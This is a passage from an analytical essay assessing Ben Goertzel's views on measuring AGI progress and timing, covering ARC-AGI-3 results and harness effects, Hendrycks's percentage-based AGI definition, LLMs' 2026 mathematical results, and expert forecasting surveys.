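The practical conclusion is that AGI developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results." Goertzel and Wigmore anticipate the objection that this excuses a project from ever showing any. They reply that they would love to have a rigorous test, not least to persuade funders and sceptics, and would celebrate if someone found one.

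This is a fair answer to an accusation about motives, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two unimpressive projects that would score about the same, one with six good components and the other at a dead end. Developers could still predict how much each new component should help the existing ones. For instance, if OpenCog's logical component is supposed to narrow its evolutionary search, its developers can measure whether it does.

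Readers proposed their own tests. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, wanted a record of how a system had acquired its skills. Goertzel answered that someone could cheat by building in the finished skills and revealing them gradually. Josh Jordan suggested the Hutter Prize, which rewards better compression of text. Goertzel thought that small gains would come from tinkering with existing compressors, that dramatic gains would be extremely hard, and that intermediate gains might not be feasible.

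That last judgement has not held up. A program that predicts the next word well can store a text in fewer bits, so compressing text and predicting it are nearly the same problem, and LLMs learn by predicting text. Their developers made a great deal of intermediate progress, with models becoming useful for more and more things as their predictions improved.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

The closest current equivalent of the video-game scenario is ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two, a system sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules, and even the goal, by trying things.

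People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, released it in March 2026, the best score reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares how many actions Astra and about 500 members of the public needed. On 96% of levels Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed about half as many.

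These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and relays its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The table combines the highest scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-harness scores reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

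| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Chollet's rule for which column counts, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports it, bars a harness built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. That seems reasonable, since nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by erasing their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness too, and now publishes both figures.

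Comparing the two harnesses also comes close to the experiment that Goertzel and Wigmore's argument needs, which is to remove one part of a system and test what remains. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.0% with the adapter and 17.5% without it. At the maximum setting, the score fell less, from 98.6% to 62.7%. Losing one kind of memory can therefore severely impair a capable system, much as cognitive synergy predicts. But the impaired versions still scored above zero, and the benchmark ranked them sensibly between the March models and the complete system.

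Narrow methods have solved many of the older ARC puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a specialised network with only 7 million adjustable weights that solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1. Faisal mentions another, with 76 million weights and no prior training, that reached about 36% on ARC-AGI-2. Few people would call either network a partial AGI, so a middling score on these puzzles is weak evidence of progress towards AGI.

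Contest entries fall between such networks and general models. The winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3. It starts from a freely available LLM and adds a lot of machinery for the contest. In the games, its agents test guesses about the rules with short runs of moves, then save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. This resembles synergy, but Goertzel and Wigmore's version also requires that removing a few parts would leave the rest almost useless.

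GPT-6 Astra is harder to dismiss as a puzzle-solver because it is a general model using general settings. But ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and cover only part of the 2012 roadmap's scope, which extended to flight simulators and three-dimensional shooting games. OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% result, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

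ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Instead of estimating that a model is, say, 60% of the way to AGI, it looks for tasks that people still find easy and machines find hard. When models master one set of tasks, it builds another. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas. The disadvantage of this method is that beating a benchmark shows only that one gap has closed, not how many are left.

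### Putting a percentage on it

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measure progress towards AGI as a percentage. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their scoring is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. They take ten broad abilities from the theory, give each a maximum of 10 points and divide each into narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's guesses. Examiners have no fixed set of questions and can use the best tests available for each skill, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the exam.

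| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

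The idea has a precedent in the 2012 roadmap, where Adams and colleagues suggested that a system could claim interesting progress if it did well in 25% of their areas of competence, across several scenarios. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% its creators could say they were almost there. Adams and colleagues offered this as a rough, qualitative guide, not a precise measure of the distance to AGI. Goertzel was a co-author, though a year earlier he and Wigmore had argued that partial progress might be impossible to measure. The two positions are compatible if a half-built AGI would never reach 50%, so that any system that did would be either nearly finished or a set of narrow programs joined by a big switch statement.

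GPT-5's score of 57% means that it was 57% of the way to AGI only if the abilities simply add up. A model with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage, where it scored 0, would total 90%, but it would retain nothing it learned from one day to the next. The 90% is a fair description if engineers can add a memory without disturbing the other abilities, but if those abilities have to be rebuilt around the memory, the model is much further from AGI than its score suggests. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both this model and GPT-5 a total of 0. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory can't be used to choose between adding and multiplying, because it describes how abilities vary among people, all of whom already have a complete mind.

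The total is therefore best read as a measure of breadth. It is still useful because breadth is a large part of what "general" means, and the rise from 27 to 57 came from seven different abilities, which one would not expect from a program tuned for a single task. The individual rows are more useful than the total. An engineer can see from them that long-term memory storage was still at zero after two years of rapid improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills, so a machine could score 100% and still be unable to make a cup of coffee.

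## How have its judgements about routes and timing held up?

The abstract of Goertzel's 2014 survey lists four approaches without ranking them. His most testable judgement about them is a 2015 statement about emergentist systems. By 2023, LLMs had proved him wrong about complex language, leaving only his claim that nobody had got abstract reasoning from a purely emergentist system. That year he also argued that improving LLMs step by step was not a viable route to human-level AGI, at least with the computing power people could realistically assemble.

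### The 2023 case against LLMs

Goertzel called GPT-4 and its contemporaries "closed-scope" AI. They cover much of what people have written about on the internet, far more than any individual knows, so they don't look narrow. But their scope ends with what people knew how to do when the developers collected the data. A hundred years ago nobody could do many of the tasks now described online, and Goertzel doubted that a system of this kind could have invented them.

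He blamed the way LLMs store knowledge. In his account, an LLM is mostly a huge collection of special cases, with weights that determine which of them matter in a given situation, while a human brain builds abstract models and keeps them. He acknowledged exceptions, such as a network trained on moves from the board game Othello that had formed an internal picture of the board. But it needed a lot of repetitive data, and he didn't think this was a strength of such networks.

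One of his examples came from Selmer Bringsjord, a logician who spoke at the AGI conference in June 2023. Bringsjord asked for a whole number n such that, if n is prime, every positive whole number is prime. Any number that isn't prime will do, such as 4, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. GPT-4 failed, although it could recite the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes. Goertzel himself reported that by September it gave the right answer with the help of a plugin that ran code.

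He also argued that errors compound. If a model gets each step of an argument right 95% of the time, it has only an 8% chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step the chance rises to 61%, but over 300 steps it falls to 5%. Goertzel therefore thought that a model might produce little enough nonsense to please users but still far too much for serious research. It seemed intuitively clear to him that "no variation on transformers", the neural network design behind LLMs, would reach human level in complex reasoning, by which he meant PhD research.

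### What happened by 2026

That forecast looks wrong three years later. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. If all the agents ran the whole time, they used about a hundred years of machine time in total, which is a lot of computing but evidently not an unrealistic amount.

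The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for originality, but they still completed a long and difficult argument, which Goertzel's point about compounding errors suggested they couldn't do.

Goertzel described a software test based on his and his colleagues' attempt to use LLMs to search for music. When they asked GPT-4 for happy instrumental pop with no vocals, it recommended songs by Ed Sheeran and Coldplay. They got a useful tool for advertisers only by having the LLM translate requests into tags for an ordinary music search engine. Goertzel observed that most of the general intelligence in this product came from its human designer. He wrote that an LLM-based system that could build the whole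 app from a one-sentence request would be a step closer to human-level AGI, at least in app design. He thought it possible, but not obvious, that upgraded LLMs would manage this. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can easily build a simple app of this kind.

Whether these agents are emergentist or hybrid depends partly on how the terms are defined. Each has a neural network at its centre but can also run code, and a symbolic proof checker verified the Navier–Stokes proof. Goertzel considered GPT-4 partly hybrid once it could call Wolfram Alpha, a symbolic calculation system. His 2015 statement was only about purely emergentist systems, so it is wrong only if the 2026 agents are emergentist. His 2023 forecast is wrong either way, because he explicitly counted tool-using systems as LLMs so long as the LLM did most of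 the coordinating. He also thought that LLMs represented knowledge in the wrong way to be the "central hub" of a hybrid, which is the role they now play.

The emergentist reading seems closer to the truth. A proof checker can't suggest good steps, so the ideas had to come from the networks (or from Buckmaster). The checker stops errors from compounding by rejecting bad steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and retries each rejected step needs about 53 attempts, on average, to complete 50 valid steps. The model may still follow a valid argument to a dead end, which is a good reason to run thousands of agents at once.

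Goertzel had seen an early version of this remedy, in which GPT-4 wrote programs to check its own answers. He reported that its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 54% to 84% with this method. He expected such methods to improve products, but not to make complex reasoning good enough for real work in science.

### Goertzel's best reply, and the core AGI hypothesis

Goertzel could reply that mathematics and programming are special because a computer can often check the answers with little computation. Developers can therefore reward a model for huge numbers of correct answers and greatly widen its scope, even though that scope remains closed. They can't do this nearly as easily for running a school or deciding which scientific question is worth asking. The agents also didn't choose the Navier–Stokes problem. In 2023 Goertzel contrasted systems that pursue a user's goal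 with people, whose goals develop along with the rest of their lives.

This is a good argument that the agents fall short of human-level AGI, which requires at least human ability in every main area. It gives weaker support to the claim about closed scope. The finished proof can't have been in the training data, since nobody had found it. Goertzel could say that the methods were there and the agents only recombined them, but then a great deal of human mathematics would be closed-scope too. A better test, based on his remark about the tasks of a hundred years ago, would be to train a model only on texts written before 1926 and see how much of the next century's science it can work out.

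He could also say that the 2026 models are no longer LLMs in his sense, because his definition excluded future systems with radically new internal designs. Companies publish little about what is inside their best models, so outsiders can't rule this out. But much of the progress has a more ordinary explanation. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that four existing sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more text, rewarding successful answers, giving models longer to reason, and building better software around them so they could act as agents. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that all four were still working that October.

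The progress of LLMs counts against the core AGI hypothesis, which holds that building broad intelligence is a different kind of task from building narrow AI. LLMs began as text predictors, and their developers made them much broader by improving them step by step. The hypothesis could still be true of the work that remains, particularly giving a model a lasting memory. But it would have been poor advice for the past decade, because the developers who ignored it made most of the progress.

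The hypothesis has always been vague about how many added parts make a system different in kind, but in 2023 Goertzel listed some upgrades he would consider modest, including updating the network as new data arrived, connecting it to an external memory, letting it control when it used that memory, and giving it a knowledge store shared with other tools. If an LLM with these upgrades became a human-level AGI, the hypothesis would fail by his own standard.

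Memory complicates this. In the same paper, Goertzel says that simply adding long-term memory to an LLM would not be enough for pursuing complicated goals over time, and that integrating it properly would soon lead well beyond LLMs. So the answer may depend on how much of the model engineers have to rebuild.

Goertzel's discussion of computational limits contains a similar tension. He cites a proof by Michael Hahn that the attention mechanism in transformers can't handle arbitrarily deep nesting, such as brackets within brackets, unless the network grows with the input. But he also cites Dale Schuurmans, who showed that an existing language model with an external memory could imitate a universal computer without any change to its weights. A fairly simple addition may therefore remove a fundamental limit of the network alone. However, Schuurmans only showed what such a system can compute in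 principle, which doesn't establish what it can learn to do well.

### The other routes

Hyperon, the successor to Goertzel's own project, OpenCog, keeps the shared graph of knowledge and adds a programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are stored in the graph, so the system can inspect and change its own methods. An LLM can be one component. Hyperon would translate the LLM's sentences into MeTTa, reason about them logically, and turn the conclusions back into text for retraining the LLM. The LLM would spot surface patterns, and the rest of the system would do most of the abstract thinking.

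Goertzel's 2023 paper describes this as a design, illustrates it with Othello and gives no test results. None of the best-known AI results of 2026 came from Hyperon. If Goertzel and Wigmore were right that an unfinished AGI can look unimpressive, this does not rule out Hyperon's approach, but LLMs were useful long before they were finished.

Symbolic AI has had more success as a tool than as a complete mind. Even Soar is now partly neural, and proof checkers verify work that LLM-based agents produce. Researchers have combined symbolic and neural methods, much as the hybrid camp hoped, but the neural network controls the combined system.

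Research on cognitive architectures has also produced a useful checklist. In 2017 researchers combined ideas from the architectures Soar, ACT-R and Sigma into a "standard model" of the mind, with separate parts for perception, action, working memory, factual memory and skills. Goertzel used it to examine the LLMs of 2023. He found that they had a sophisticated working memory for language, but no lifelong memory of events and nothing like human memory for skills. The comparison is useful for finding gaps, though it can't show that a machine has to fill them the way people do.

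Scaled-down universal agents have not become a practical route to AGI either, but the universalist preference for short explanations reappears in a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his student Edward Hu. They would pair an LLM with a second learner that looks for concise rules behind the LLM's sprawling patterns. Goertzel notes that this kind of learning has proved mostly intractable at scale, but that nobody had tried it with the resources behind GPT-4.

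The change in the field was hard to see from a list of projects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 72 projects in 2020, treating a small research group the same as OpenAI, which released GPT-3 that year. The total had barely changed since 2017, but a few projects could now spend far more on computing than the rest. As recently as 2018, the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* had reported that no approach had yet proved much better than the others.

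### When did they expect AGI?

The abstract of Goertzel's survey gives no date for AGI and doesn't discuss its risks or benefits. Five years earlier, in March 2009, he, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel had questioned 21 people about AGI's timing, risks and benefits at AGI-09, a conference in Washington DC. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists the respondents as eleven academics, six of them PhD students; eight researchers from companies and independent organisations; a non-profit administrator; and a patent attorney.

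The participants gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science and surpassing humans. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median dates for the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The organisers told any participants who asked that they should assume a one-hour test, because chatbots might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. The test GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 lasted five minutes, so the result doesn't settle whether 2040 was too late.

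Some of the participants' comments have held up better than the predicted dates. One participant warned that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child. Another said that passing the Turing test would require faking human irrationality and imperfection, which fits the fact that GPT-4.5 needed a human persona to pass.

The participants' views on funding have held up poorly. When asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year (or $1 billion, in some copies with a typo), they moved their dates by only a few years. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that they were particularly sceptical about concentrating the money on a few approaches, and most preferred to combine many. One feared that scholars would turn to making money and to administration, and several cited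 the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, an expensive effort built on a single paradigm. Companies have since spent enormous sums on scaling up neural networks, and this has worked far better than the participants expected.

The 21 participants disagreed most about risk. The organisers asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four participants put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Some worried more about the AGI itself, and others about the people controlling it. One participant imagined benefits including great wealth, better health and a long, early retirement for everyone.

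People who attend an AGI conference are probably more optimistic about AGI than most AI researchers, as AI Impacts points out. A later poll gives some idea of how much this matters. In 2012–13 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives these medians:

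| Group | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference participants | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference participants | 43% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek AI association members | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

The AGI group's 50% date was eight to ten years earlier than the other two groups' dates, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty within each group.

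Goertzel's own forecasts were much bolder. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) set out a roadmap that they thought could be completed "in a decade or less", though they acknowledged that this was hard to estimate. One architecture would learn game playing, robotics, genomics, conversation, theorem proving and programming at the same time, because developing it for a single application would make it lose its generality. Ten years later, OpenCog had not produced a human-level AGI. The advice to use one system for many kinds of work was sound, but it has worked better with LLMs than with OpenCog.

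At a conference in Prague in 2018, Goertzel said human-level AI was less than ten years away. He believed researchers already had the core algorithms and mainly needed to connect them differently. In a light-hearted round of predictions on the last day, he chose December 8, 2026, his 60th birthday, and said he would delay AGI until then to have a great party. The World Economic Forum warned readers that some answers in that round were jokes. As of December 5, 2026, neither that date nor the 2028 deadline implied by his serious forecast has passed.

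The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates in spring 2026. Assuming that AGI comes this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. The 2009 survey's date was for a different milestone, passing as human in conversation, so the ten-year difference doesn't show that AGI has moved further away. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the 2026 panel's AGI must outperform experts in the top tenth of their fields across non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

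Even for such a demanding milestone, the panel's dates may be too late. Todd compared various forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This result supports Todd's own argument in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, although he found that his own forecasts had also underestimated progress. These errors are a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel did, though errors over 18 months don't show that a forecast for 2047 is wrong.
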